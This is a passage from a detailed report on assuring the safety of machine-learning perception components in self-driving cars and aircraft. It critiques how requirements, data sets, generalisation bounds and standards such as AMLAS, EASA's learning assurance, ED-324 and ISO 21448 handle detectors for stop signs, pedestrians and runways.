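If the limit is one missed sign per 1,000 miles, the last detector misses 25 times as many signs as allowed, yet still meets the requirement that engineers derived from that limit. The case of independent errors is a poor guide because real errors are likely to be strongly correlated, since successive frames show the same sign with the same graffiti or the same branch in front of it.

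Counting frames causes another problem when traffic is slow. A car in a queue records hundreds of easy, close-up frames as it creeps towards a sign. These raise the percentage without making the detector better at detecting signs that the car approaches at speed.

Engineers could avoid both problems by writing the requirement per sign. For example, they could require the probability of missing a sign in ten consecutive frames to be below a stated value. Testing would then need complete approaches to many different signs, and a large collection of separate images would not be enough.

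### False detections and positions

A car that stops for a sign that isn't there may be hit from behind. Hawkins's second requirement, SR2, is that when there is no stop sign on the planned path, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".

SR2 has at least three readings. The intended one is that the component must correctly report no sign with a probability above 99 per cent, so that false detections occur in fewer than 1 per cent of frames. Read literally, SR2 only forbids a probability of false detection above 99 per cent, so a detector that reported nonexistent signs in 98 per cent of frames would satisfy it. A developer might also take the figure to be the network's confidence score for each detection, and conclude that a false detection with a score of 98 per cent is acceptable. Paterson and colleagues remove the ambiguity by requiring the probability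 of a false detection to be below 1 per cent in each frame.

Even the clear version depends on the rest of the car. At 30 frames per second, an error rate of 1 per cent gives about 1,080 false detections an hour. If the decision software waits for three detections in a row and the errors are independent, false alarms fall to roughly one every nine hours. If a red advertising board that looks like a stop sign causes the errors, they are not independent, and waiting for three detections does little good.

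The third requirement, SR3, is that the system shall detect stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. It is meant to keep the car from obeying a sign that applies to other traffic.

### One score for three requirements

Developers cannot train a network directly on requirements stated in metres and missed signs, so Hawkins converts all three into one. MLR1 requires the detector to have a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. This score combines recall (the share of real signs that the detector finds), precision (the share of its detections that are real) and the placement of its boxes around the signs. It measures placement by intersection over union, the area shared by the drawn box and the true box divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and one is shifted 20 pixels sideways from the other, the value is 8,000/12,000, or 0.67.

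A high overlap does not guarantee an accurate position on the road. If a box is 2 per cent too small in both dimensions but lies wholly inside the true box, the overlap is 96 per cent. But a car that estimates distance from apparent size will place a sign that is 80 metres away about 1.6 metres too far off, which violates SR3.

Hawkins asks developers to justify the threshold by showing that any overlap poor enough to violate MLR1 also violates the distance limit in SR3. That would show only that MLR1 is no stricter than SR3. The safety argument needs the converse, that every position error that violates SR3 also violates MLR1. Paterson and colleagues reverse the implication in the same way.

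A combined score also lets strength on one measure offset weakness on another, so a detector could reach 0.90 without meeting both SR1 and SR2. Hawkins acknowledges that developers need to understand how the three measures combine. Separate thresholds would be easier to defend and more consistent with the warning in AMLAS against relying on a single measure.

### Data and tests for the stop-sign detector

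The robustness requirement, MLR2, is that the detector must reach the same score across six features of the environment: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. Hawkins then derives five data requirements and checks them against about 52,000 images from Germany, covering 43 classes of traffic sign, although the car is for British roads.

| Data requirement | What the check found or changed |
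|---|---|
| DR1: images are representative of those from the car's own camera | The cameras differ, but have comparable performance and the same resolution |
| DR2: all signs in the images occur on UK roads | The developers removed images of irrelevant signs |
| DR3: each box contains the whole sign, even if something obscures part of it | The developers trained the labelling staff and checked a random sample |
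| DR4: there are equal numbers of samples for each sign in the UK regulations | The developers merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and discarded surplus speed-limit signs |
| DR5: samples represent each viable combination of the six features | There were too few images of heavy rain, so the developers added synthetic ones |

The check exposes real gaps, such as the shortage of rain, but others remain. Removing German signs does not add the British signs missing from the set. Merging the wildlife warnings balances the classes, but DR4 requires balance between individual signs. Because Germans drive on the right, most signs in the images will be on the opposite side of the road from where a British driver would expect them, but the check on DR1 compares only the cameras.

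Completeness is the most demanding property. Hawkins gives four levels each for rain, fog and glare, and three each for the other features, which makes 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations. If all of them were viable for all 43 classes, the developers would need 74,304 images to have one of each, more than the data set contains. Many combinations will not be viable, so someone has to decide which ones to exclude.

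The developers build the model by further training a network from an autonomous truck, reasoning that the two vehicles encounter similar scenes. They produce many candidates and discard those that fail MLR1 or MLR2 on the internal test data. From the rest, they choose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections, and record the reason.

People outside the development team then assemble the verification set. They add images that are difficult for human drivers or for earlier automated systems, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. Fog is particularly hard for this car's camera, and Hawkins wants evidence that the detector copes with it at least as well as a competent human driver. The test increases artificial haze until the model's score falls below 0.90, which happens at a haze level of 0.5.

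Paterson and colleagues describe the corresponding graph as illustrative, and they would accept the result if 0.5 exceeds the haze expected in normal operation. Somebody therefore has to relate a setting in image-processing software to the density of real fog. Neither work includes measurements of human drivers, so the comparison that Hawkins wants is still missing. DeepCert, the tool used for the test, can also prove that haze below a given level will not change the classification of any image in the verification set, but the proof does not extend to other images. Such proofs currently require too much computation for many of the large networks used in industry.

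If the detector fails in dense fog, its developers can collect more data, or they can ask the vehicle's engineers to restrict the car to lighter fog. The use case ends with verification of the component. Paterson and colleagues continue to deployment, where the car's computer needs a compressed version of the model that stores its weights less precisely. They repeat the tests on that computer because compression may have made the detector worse. Neither version of the example goes back to its starting point and counts missed signs per 1,000 miles.

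### Pedestrians at crossings

In an earlier study, *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) tested real data and a real model against requirements of this kind. Their scenario was a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing on a British road in daylight. They trained a neural network on JAAD, a public set of videos recorded from cars in North America and Eastern Europe.

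Their main performance requirement is that the car shall identify pedestrians on or near the crossing from 50 metres away. They assume the car is travelling at 60 km/h and slows by 20 km/h each second when braking. Braking would then take 25 metres, and the other 25 metres give the car about 1.5 seconds to decide. They also require the detector to detect each pedestrian in at least four out of five frames and to place each within 50 centimetres of their true position.

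The limit of one frame in five applies to each pedestrian separately, so in that respect it is much stricter than the stop-sign detector's 95 per cent, although the number looks looser. If a detector missed one pedestrian in twenty in every frame where that pedestrian appeared, it would satisfy a rule like SR1 but fail this one.

Gauerhof and colleagues wrote 14 requirements for the data and judged only two of them to be clearly satisfied, both about the camera. The other checks found these gaps:

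- The videos show no British roads, and so no pelican crossings, a British type with traffic lights.
- There are no people with disabilities, nobody with an umbrella and nobody running. The authors also found a lack of variety in skin colour and ethnicity.
- Some videos show snow or rain, but none show fog, although the car is supposed to operate in it.
- Most pedestrians are very close to the camera, while the car has to recognise them at 50 metres.
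- No images show the effects of a worn or damaged camera.
- The documentation does not explain how anyone checked the labels.

The network performed poorly on pedestrians who appeared small in the image. The table shows the log-average miss rate, which is the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over settings that allow from few to many false alarms.

| Height in the image (pixels) | Fully visible | 25–75% hidden | More than 75% hidden |
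|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75 | 46.8% | 54.1% | 62.2% |
| 75–100 | 20.2% | 28.9% | 36.5% |
| 100–200 | 8.0% | 16.1% | 25.7% |
| 200–400 | 7.5% | 13.2% | 19.1% |
| 400–600 | 10.8% | 21.2% | 31.0% |

The first row matters most for the braking decision. The car's camera produces images 1,280 pixels wide. If its field of view is 50 degrees, an adult 1.7 metres tall will be about 47 pixels high at 50 metres, slightly below the smallest size in the table. The overall miss rate for pedestrians taller than 50 pixels was 29 per cent, but the network did worse than this at the sizes that the requirement depends on.

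Gauerhof and colleagues could not test several requirements for the model. They had no software to follow each pedestrian from frame to frame, so they could not check the limit of one miss in five. They could not assess robustness across British roads because the images came from only five locations, and mostly from one. They also had neither images nor a validated simulation of camera wear.

The study makes a good case for writing data requirements down. A miss rate measured on JAAD could not have revealed that the data contained no fog or wheelchair users. But the requirements are often vague. All five completeness requirements specify a "sufficient" range of something, such as weather or distances, without defining how much is sufficient. They help a reviewer notice that fog is missing, but developers still can't tell from them when they have collected enough.

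### What remains unsolved

Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), both members of the York group, survey the research on such requirements in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*. They conclude that AMLAS, the 2021 guidance on which Hawkins is first author, sets out what developers need to demonstrate but gives no detailed method for writing the requirements or judging whether they are adequate.

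The difficulty arises partly because people apply concepts inconsistently. In an experiment that the survey cites, people labelled a set of web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average only 81 per cent of their second labels matched the first. If the labels are part of the specification, the specification changes with the labeller's mood or memory. Software that helps labellers organise their decisions has improved consistency, but it cannot define concepts such as "pedestrian" for them.

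Robustness has no agreed formal definition. Some researchers mean resistance to image noise and others mean resistance to deliberate attacks, and neither covers everything that can change on a road. Terms for data quality, such as "sufficient" and "consistent", need a benchmark, and Shahbeigi and Hawkins found only one research project that tried to build one. They also report that high recall does not translate directly into safety, because the consequences of a miss depend on the situation.

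The survey found few practical ways to trace a requirement from the whole system down to the model. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) attempt this for a network that finds lane markings to help keep a car in the centre of its lane on a US highway. The top requirement is that the probability of the car leaving the safe area shall be below 10⁻⁸ per hour. From this they derive that the software estimating the car's position may not have a sideways error above 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. Their figures imply 100 frames per second, so 143 frames is about 1.4 seconds, or 44 metres of travel.

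SR1 lacks a limit on consecutive errors, and Shahbeigi and colleagues make the number of inputs a standard part of their template for requirements. They then convert the limit into an accuracy per frame, which again depends on how errors are correlated. The probability of 143 wrong frames in a row must stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. If errors were independent, the network could be wrong in 86 per cent of frames and still meet this target, because 0.86¹⁴³ is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. They instead assume that errors tend to persist, and calculate that the network may be wrong in at most 2.7 per cent of frames. This assumption lowers the permitted error rate by a factor of about 30, but they do not support it with measurements.

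Their derivation is weaker in its later steps. An error rate of at most 2.7 per cent means an accuracy of at least 0.973, but they require only 0.889, which allows about four times as many errors. They attribute the difference to safeguards elsewhere in the system and to validation results, but do not show how these lead to 0.889. They still use the 2.7 per cent limit to derive the thresholds for recall (0.910) and precision (0.995).

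The requirement on position limits the mean squared error to 0.66 metres, but squared error is measured in square metres. If the limit is 0.66 square metres, the typical error could be 0.81 metres, which is more than the 0.66 metres the car can tolerate. Because the limit applies to an average, some errors could also be much larger.

Shahbeigi and colleagues recognise that probabilities do not cover every failure. If a certain kind of worn road marking always causes the network to make an error, the error will persist for as long as the marking does. They say that developers must eliminate such failures before release, and that any reproducible failure found during validation invalidates the earlier assumptions, so developers must repeat the safety process. This is a demanding rule for a component that nobody expects to be free of errors. If a pedestrian detector consistently missed people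 in wheelchairs, its developers would have to repeat the process however high its average score.

Shahbeigi and colleagues also depart from AMLAS on robustness. They divide the operational design domain into smaller parts, such as a highway in sunshine and the same highway in rain, and set performance requirements for each part instead of writing separate robustness requirements. Together the parts must cover every condition that affects the model. This would prevent good results in sunshine from hiding bad ones in rain, but developers still need to know which conditions matter and how finely to divide them. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the data requirements for each part to future work.

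## Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation is probably the strictest test of whether assurance arguments can still centre on requirements, because its authorities expect engineers to trace critical airborne code to requirements. In its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) keeps the requirements-based approach for whole systems and changes the method only for the parts of a design that come from training. It calls the method for those parts learning assurance.

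Learning assurance means all the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The learned component should then meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance", generalise sufficiently to new inputs and be sufficiently robust. The levels in the title describe how much authority the system has. At Level 1 it assists a person who decides and acts. At Level 2 it can act by itself under a person's oversight, and at Level 3 that person is remote or absent.

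A learned system's behaviour may be difficult to describe fully by breaking down requirements, as EASA (2026) acknowledges in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. EASA's 2024 guidance therefore has a separate part on risk mitigation, for the risk that remains when developers cannot fully explain a model.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from system requirements to code and then up through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA's process joins two Vs into a W. The first V ends when developers have verified a trained model, such as a neural network that finds the runway in camera images for a landing aid. The second ends when they have verified the version that runs on the aircraft.

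The developers start with requirements for the network and the processing around it, covering safety, security, function and interfaces. They also define the conditions in which this component has to work, which EASA calls its operational design domain. Car makers use that term for the conditions in which the whole system has to work, which EASA calls the operational domain. The two sets of conditions can differ. If pilots may use the landing aid in visibility of 2 kilometres but the network needs 5, the system must handle the conditions in between some other way. The network's domain also includes properties that matter only for a camera, such as contrast and blur from vibration.

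This definition determines what data the developers need, but EASA leaves open how to write it. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a set of tables for doing so. They tried the tables on a collision-avoidance system and defined its domain in more detail than earlier researchers had for the same use. They state that their framework meets only some of EASA's objectives and cannot support a complete assurance case.

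In the next step, data management, the developers collect and label images and divide them into three sets. They train models on the first, use the second (the "validation" set) to compare candidate models, and keep the third for testing. They also record where the images came from and how they were altered. EASA expects strict separation of the sets for more critical applications, but might accept some shared data for less critical ones. Sharing data seems a poor way to save effort, because any overlap can inflate the test score.

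The developers then train the network. In 2025, three aviation industry engineers, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compared the European and American approaches in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They explain that EASA prefers developers to rely as little as possible on the training software and to concentrate on the finished, fixed model. If developers want to use the training process as evidence, they must also show that its tools are trustworthy.

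Four steps remain:

1. The developers verify the trained model. They measure its performance on the test set, check how it responds to noise and unusual conditions, and estimate how well it will generalise.
2. They implement it for the aircraft's computer, which has far less capacity than the machines used for training. They must document every conversion and show that it did not make the model worse.
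3. They verify the implemented model on the target computer. If they later change that computer, they must work out which evidence still applies.
4. People independent of the development check the data sets and the learning process. Engineers then verify the system's requirements in the conventional way.

### What a generalisation guarantee would have to show

Aviation Today's *EASA awaits industry feedback initial regulatory guidance machine learning algorithms aircraft systems* (2021) quotes an EASA draft that described the main challenge as "providing guarantees" that training on sampled data would generalise to unseen operational data. EASA's 2024 guidance asks instead for "an adequate level of confidence", although its objective LM-04 still calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds.

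The simplest bound applies to a finished model that developers test on n new images. If the images are independent and occur as often in the test as in service, then with probability 1 − δ

E ≤ E_test + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where E is the error rate in service and E_test is the measured rate. With 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.012. A runway detector that is wrong on 1 per cent of the test images is therefore wrong on at most 2.2 per cent in service, with 95 per cent confidence.

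Both conditions are hard to meet. If the 10,000 images are frames from 50 landings, and the errors within each landing are almost fully correlated, the test gives little more information than 50 independent images would, and the margin grows to about 0.17. The test images must also include each type of runway, weather and light in the proportions pilots will encounter, and developers can only estimate those proportions before the product is in use.

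A more ambitious bound would start from the error on the training data. It has to allow for all the models that training could have produced, because the algorithm picked one that fits those data well. If there are M possible models, a standard bound is

E ≤ E_train + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

A small network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each has 2³²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. Its developers would need about 1.1 billion independent training examples to reduce the margin to 0.01. Researchers have derived tighter bounds, but these are often too loose to be useful for large networks.

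Both bounds limit how often the model fails but still allow some failures, so they cannot show that it "will not fail under new inputs", which is how Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the purpose of this evidence. The failure rate is also an average over the whole domain, so a detector could miss the runway on every approach to one snowy airport and still satisfy the bound. A safety argument would need a limit on dangerous errors in each important part of the domain, and support for the assumptions about how often each condition occurs.

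EASA commissioned a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), partly to find out how developers could obtain such a guarantee. The consortium of Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis also studied representative data and robustness. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the announcement of the final report, says the consortium assessed methods and tools on complex aviation use cases and proposed a generic pipeline for carrying out the W-shaped process, but it does not list a ready-made guarantee among the results.

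Later descriptions of the practice also suggest that the problem is unsolved. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers typically combine theoretical analysis with extensive tests on varied and difficult data. MLEAP appears to have given developers better ways to collect evidence but left them to argue in each case that the evidence is enough.

### The ML constituent as the unit of assurance

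The joint committee that published the statement of concerns in 2021 has been drafting an international standard for learned components, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. The standard's central concept is the ML constituent, which SAE International & EUROCAE define as one or more models together with the data processing needed to run them, "considered as a single entity for assurance purposes". In the landing aid, the constituent might include the code that crops the camera image, the network, and the code that turns the network's output into a position.

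Engineers can trace a requirement to the constituent, though not to its individual weights, and test whether the constituent meets it. The existing standards still apply above and below the constituent, but engineers cannot do one check at the lower level. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers must wait until after integration to confirm that the implemented model behaves like the trained one, because they cannot confirm this by examining separate items of software or hardware.

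Engineers first assess how severe the consequences would be if the function failed. That severity determines which of the draft's objectives apply and what records the developers must produce. The draft covers only offline supervised learning, so the model does not change during use. It leaves information security and human factors to other work.

Because the model is fixed, the committee can treat it as ordinary software once it is deployed, either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The committee also describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", so a correct model errs no more than its requirements permit. This approach relies heavily on the thresholds, and the stop-sign detector's threshold on frames did not limit how many signs it missed.

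### What the ceiling at level C concedes

Developers cannot use the draft for anything above development assurance level C, the middle of aviation's five grades. Level C applies when a failure would have major effects but not hazardous or catastrophic ones. EASA's 2024 guidance sets the same limit for aircraft, but is one grade stricter than the draft for air traffic software on the ground.

EASA says it set this limit because there is little experience with the guidance and because some of the harder objectives have no accepted means of compliance at the highest levels. The second reason exposes a weakness in the method, since nobody has agreed on what developers should add to move a neural network from level C to level A. For conventional software, a higher level requires more evidence of a familiar kind. At level C the tests must execute every statement, and at level A they must also achieve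 modified condition/decision coverage.

Testing for longer is not a practical answer. Certification guidance for large aeroplanes sets approximate limits on how often a system may cause failures of each severity. If a system runs for n hours without such a failure, and failures occur at a constant rate, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/n per hour.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Permitted rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
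|---|---|---|---|
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |

Authorities approve conventional software based on the rigour of its development and do not require these hours of testing. If testing were the only evidence for a learned component, even level C would require 34 years of continuous operation on one machine.

Regulators therefore limit the consequences of failure as well as checking how the system was developed. The committee says that the ceiling guards against the uncertainties of a novel technology. In effect, authorities decide where to accept the argument from requirements by judging how much risk is acceptable. Designers can stay below the ceiling without improving the network if they give it a less important job, such as advising the pilots instead of steering the aircraft.

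The ceiling may be temporary, as EASA intends to revisit it as experience grows. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours per year with the same model and without a relevant failure, would reach the figure for level C in about five weeks, the figure for level B in ten years and the figure for level A in a thousand years. Service experience could therefore help justify level B, but level A would need another kind of evidence.

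It may already be possible to obtain that evidence for some tasks, such as using a neural network to imitate a collision-avoidance table. In ACAS X, such tables are too large to store easily on certified hardware. A network alone can compress them but loses some information, so researchers have proposed a hybrid design that, Werner and colleagues report, keeps the data correct. Engineers can check such a system against every entry in the original table, but they have no equivalent table of all the images that contain a runway. The draft nevertheless sets the same ceiling for both tasks.

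In conventional designs, engineers can sometimes give a part a lower assurance level than the system around it, for example because an independent part protects against its failure. EASA does not currently accept such reductions for items inside a learned constituent, which makes the ceiling harder to work around. This restriction is cautious, but it also gives designers less credit for safeguards that might improve safety more than further work on the model would.

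The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it argues that systems whose processing nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical uses, and that authorities should certify AI to the same standards as everything else. Taken literally, this would exclude most large neural networks, even at level C. EASA accepts less insight into the model if developers reduce the remaining risk in other ways.

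### Standards first or cases first

The US Federal Aviation Administration has relied more on individual projects. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the FAA distinguishes learned AI, which is fixed after training, from AI that continues to learn in service. It wants to begin with learned AI in less critical functions and to use existing processes wherever they are adequate. Where they are not, the applicant and the agency agree on a method for that product and record it in an issue paper.

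Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early example from Collins Aerospace, which replaced a computationally demanding algorithm with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The function needs only level D assurance because the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation. Collins submitted a description of the network and its domain, the training data and process, and test results against the requirements. The FAA approved an issue paper setting out how this evidence could satisfy its rules. The network still had to meet its full assurance level, even though it was only one part of the software.

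The example shows that existing procedures can accommodate a neural network, but the task is unusually favourable because the older algorithm already calculates an altitude. Engineers can use it to produce the right answer for as many test cases as they like. A company certifying a camera-based runway detector could reuse the procedure but would need a different argument that its data and labels are good enough.

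The two agencies also disagree about evidence. The FAA worries that the draft standard concentrates on how developers built a model instead of on how well the deployed model performs. It expects requirements, and evidence that the deployed system meets them, on six characteristics:

- how closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data
- the model's behaviour inside and outside its operational design domain
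- the expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in the model's output
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

This list keeps the focus on the product, but it defines unintended behaviour as whatever the model does outside its domain. By this definition, a detector that finds runways by their brightness behaves as intended as long as it stays inside the domain. The definition therefore misses much of what the innocuity premise is supposed to cover.

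In practice, the EASA and FAA routes overlap. EASA also deals with early applications individually, through special conditions based on its concept papers. The FAA supports industry standards and has taken part in the committee. Its report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), on research from 2021 to 2024, recommends new standards and certification processes for AI. It also examines run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks the learned component during flight so that the system can respond if the component behaves unsafely. The roadmap's preference for existing processes seems more like a starting point than a permanent alternative to new standards.

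Bezzecchi and colleagues want a single process because manufacturers might otherwise have to certify the same product twice, at a cost that could keep it off the market. Their employers would benefit from a single process, but the concern is reasonable. Learned components do not yet have an equivalent of DO-178C that both agencies accept.

### The position in October 2026

The joint standard is still a draft. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) listed ED-324 among the standards under development. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with reports on use cases and on reinforcement learning due in June 2027.

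EASA has begun making rules without waiting for the standard. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA told Halldale that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and does not permit learning during operation, so developers would have to update models offline through a controlled process.

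The consultation closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments on the proposal. A second proposal, which is meant to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, had not yet appeared either. Bezzecchi and colleagues had reported that EASA was concerned the standard might arrive too late to support this rulemaking, and the delay to December makes that more likely.

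EASA has proposed extending its guidance to harder cases. Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, released on 3 June 2026 for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules or logic) and Level 3 systems (EASA, 2026). Many of the early applications depend on a person who can notice a wrong answer and override it in time, and Level 3 removes that safeguard.

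## Organising the argument by sources of failure

A safety argument can have a main branch for each way a learned component may fail. Each branch contains the claim that developers have removed that source of failure or reduced it far enough. Much of the work on this kind of argument comes from the German car industry, and the usual example is a deep neural network (a network with many layers) that finds pedestrians in camera images.

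### Harm without a fault

A detector can miss a person even when every part of the car works as its designers intended. ISO 26262 doesn't cover this case because it deals with faults. ISO 21448 covers it under the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. ISO issued the standard as a provisional specification in 2019 and in full in 2022.

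A functional insufficiency is a shortfall in specification or performance, and it may do no harm until a triggering condition exposes it. Suppose a car's pedestrian detector was trained on very few images of rain and is poor at recognising dark, wet clothing. This insufficiency is present on every journey, but it is exposed when a person in a dark coat crosses the road in heavy rain. The detector misses the person, and the car does not brake.

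*Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) defines a safety concern as an underlying issue that either causes such an insufficiency or makes safety hard to assess. The shortage of rainy images is a concern because it causes misses, and so is the network's opacity, because it keeps engineers from finding out why the misses occur.

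Engineers can break this chain at several points. They can collect more images of rain, restrict the car to dry weather, or add a radar that detects the person anyway.

ISO 21448 also divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A person in plain view on a dry day | A person in a dark coat in heavy rain, where tests have shown that the detector does badly |
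| **Unknown** | An unusual hat that nobody tested but that causes no trouble | A situation that nobody has thought of and that the detector gets wrong |

Engineers reduce the known hazardous scenarios by improving the function or limiting its use. They look for unknown ones in tests and trial drives, but they can't show that they have found them all. If cars meet a certain triggering condition once every million kilometres on average, a test fleet has a 37 per cent chance of driving a million kilometres without meeting it, and must drive three million to bring that chance down to 5 per cent. Willers and colleagues also stress that traffic contains an enormous number of rare situations. Engineers therefore have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

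The doctoral thesis *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* (Gauerhof, 2024) points out that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly explains how to ensure that learned functions are safe. Researchers have therefore drawn up their own lists of what can go wrong.

### Lists of weaknesses

One of the earlier lists of sources of failure comes from *Structuring Validation Targets of a Machine Learning Function Applied to Automated Driving* (Gauerhof, Munk and Burton, 2018), which builds a safety case for pedestrian detection around underspecification, the semantic gap and the deductive gap (roughly, a conclusion that the engineers' premises do not support). The first two concern the specification, so this list is still close to the argument from requirements.

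*Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception* (Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues, 2020) lists four insufficiencies of the network itself: its black-box nature, simple performance issues, incorrect internal logic, and instability.

Willers and colleagues, who worked at the car supplier Bosch, give a more detailed list of nine concerns:

| Concern | How it can affect a pedestrian detector |
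|---|---|
| The data do not match the real world | The camera sits at a slightly different angle in each car, but all the images come from one car |
| The world changes over time | New types of vehicle appear after training |
| Nobody can understand the network's behaviour | Engineers cannot trace a miss to its cause, which makes methods such as fault tree analysis hard to apply |
| Behaviour in rare critical situations is unknown | The test drives never included the situation |
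| Confidence values are unreliable | The network is almost certain about an image unlike any it was trained on |
| The network is brittle | Noise, a slight rotation or a printed pattern changes the output |
| Test data are too similar to training data | Neighbouring frames of one video end up in both sets |
| Labels are poor | Staff overlook pedestrians, so the network learns from wrong answers and the test score misleads |
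| Metrics ignore safety | A missed person 500 metres away counts as much as one directly in front of the car |

Some of these concerns are difficult to address together. For example, if developers add rare situations to the test set, its error rate no longer estimates the error rate in ordinary driving, as with the verification set in AMLAS. They could keep a separate set of rare cases, but Willers and colleagues doubt that people can choose them well. A scene that looks ordinary to a person may be unusual for the network, because the network responds to pixel values rather than to what the scene means.

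Willers and colleagues conclude that ordinary metrics make a network look less safe than it is, because they penalise harmless misses. This is true when the network misses a person 500 metres away from a car travelling at 30 km/h. But an average score can also make a network look safer than it is, as it did for distant pedestrians in the study of crossings.

*Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023), a later set of slides, lists twelve concerns. It includes all nine from Willers and colleagues and adds implausible output, inefficient algorithms and an inadequate specification of the operational design domain.

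*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, 2024) turns such lists into a method for building a whole safety case, and applies it to a driverless regional train. Engineers using the method systematically demonstrate the absence of each concern. However, every network has problems like brittleness to some degree, so in practice engineers would have to set a limit for each concern and show that the system stays within it.

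### Catalogues by risk dimension

The AI Assessment Catalog from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, divides the subject more broadly, into six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Developers rate the need for protection in each dimension as low, medium or high, according to the damage a failure could do. Where the need is medium or high, they analyse the risks, set criteria and document their measures. A final assessment across all the dimensions deals with conflicts between them.

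A pedestrian detector can easily create such a conflict. If cars store video of the street, developers can find the pedestrians that the detector missed, but the cars also record passers-by who never agreed to be filmed. Developers might settle this by keeping only a few seconds of video around each emergency stop, blurring the faces, and documenting why they consider the remaining loss of privacy and of data on missed pedestrians acceptable.

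A catalogue of this kind helps a team focused on accidents remember privacy and fairness. It cannot replace a list of technical weaknesses, because most of the ways the detector could injure someone fall under just two of the dimensions, reliability and safety.

### One detector, four weaknesses

Schwalbe and her co-authors apply their four insufficiencies to a network that detects pedestrians and triggers emergency braking. Schwalbe's doctoral thesis, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (2022), reprints the paper and adds methods for checking a network's internal logic. The table matches each insufficiency with measures and evidence that the paper discusses.

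| Weakness | Example | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | The network does badly in rain because few training images show it | Collect data for every relevant attribute | Test results for each attribute and combination of attributes |
| Internal logic | The network reports a pedestrian below every traffic light | Build known rules into training | Checks that the network represents body parts and uses them correctly |
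| Instability | Dust on the lens changes the output | Train on altered images | Tests with noise and other small changes, and proofs where the network is small enough |
| Black-box nature | Nobody can explain a miss | Design the network to give an interpretable intermediate output | Heatmaps of the pixels that influenced an output, or rules extracted from the network |

The first three weaknesses can lead directly to an accident, while the network's black-box nature only weakens the evidence for the other three branches. Schwalbe and colleagues therefore derive safety requirements only from the first three.

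**Performance.** The developers have to show that the detector performs well overall and in each subset that matters for safety, such as children or partly hidden people. Suppose a test contains 10,000 pedestrians, 100 of them in wheelchairs. If the detector misses 60 wheelchair users and 140 other people, its overall miss rate is 2 per cent, but it misses 60 per cent of wheelchair users. Calculating the miss rate for each subset reveals this, but only if somebody thought to label wheelchair users in the test data.

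**Internal logic.** A network may give the right answer for the wrong reason, as with the pedestrians below traffic lights. Schwalbe's method attaches a small linear model to the network's intermediate output and trains it on a few labelled images to recognise a concept such as "arm" or "eye". If the small model succeeds, the network must hold information about that concept. Software can then check a rule, such as that a visible body part belongs to a person. If the small model finds an arm but the network reports nobody nearby, the network has probably missed someone.

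Schwalbe tried this on two widely used detectors. Mask R-CNN followed the rule considerably better than EfficientDet D1, which missed some people whose faces were only slightly hidden. Developers can also use the check to identify possible fixes, such as adding images of partly hidden people.

She also cautions that breaking a rule does not always mean the detector made an error, and that the rules reflect their writers' assumptions about anatomy, which could lead to unfair safety guarantees. Rules that depend on visible legs, for example, will be of little use for a wheelchair user with a blanket over their knees.

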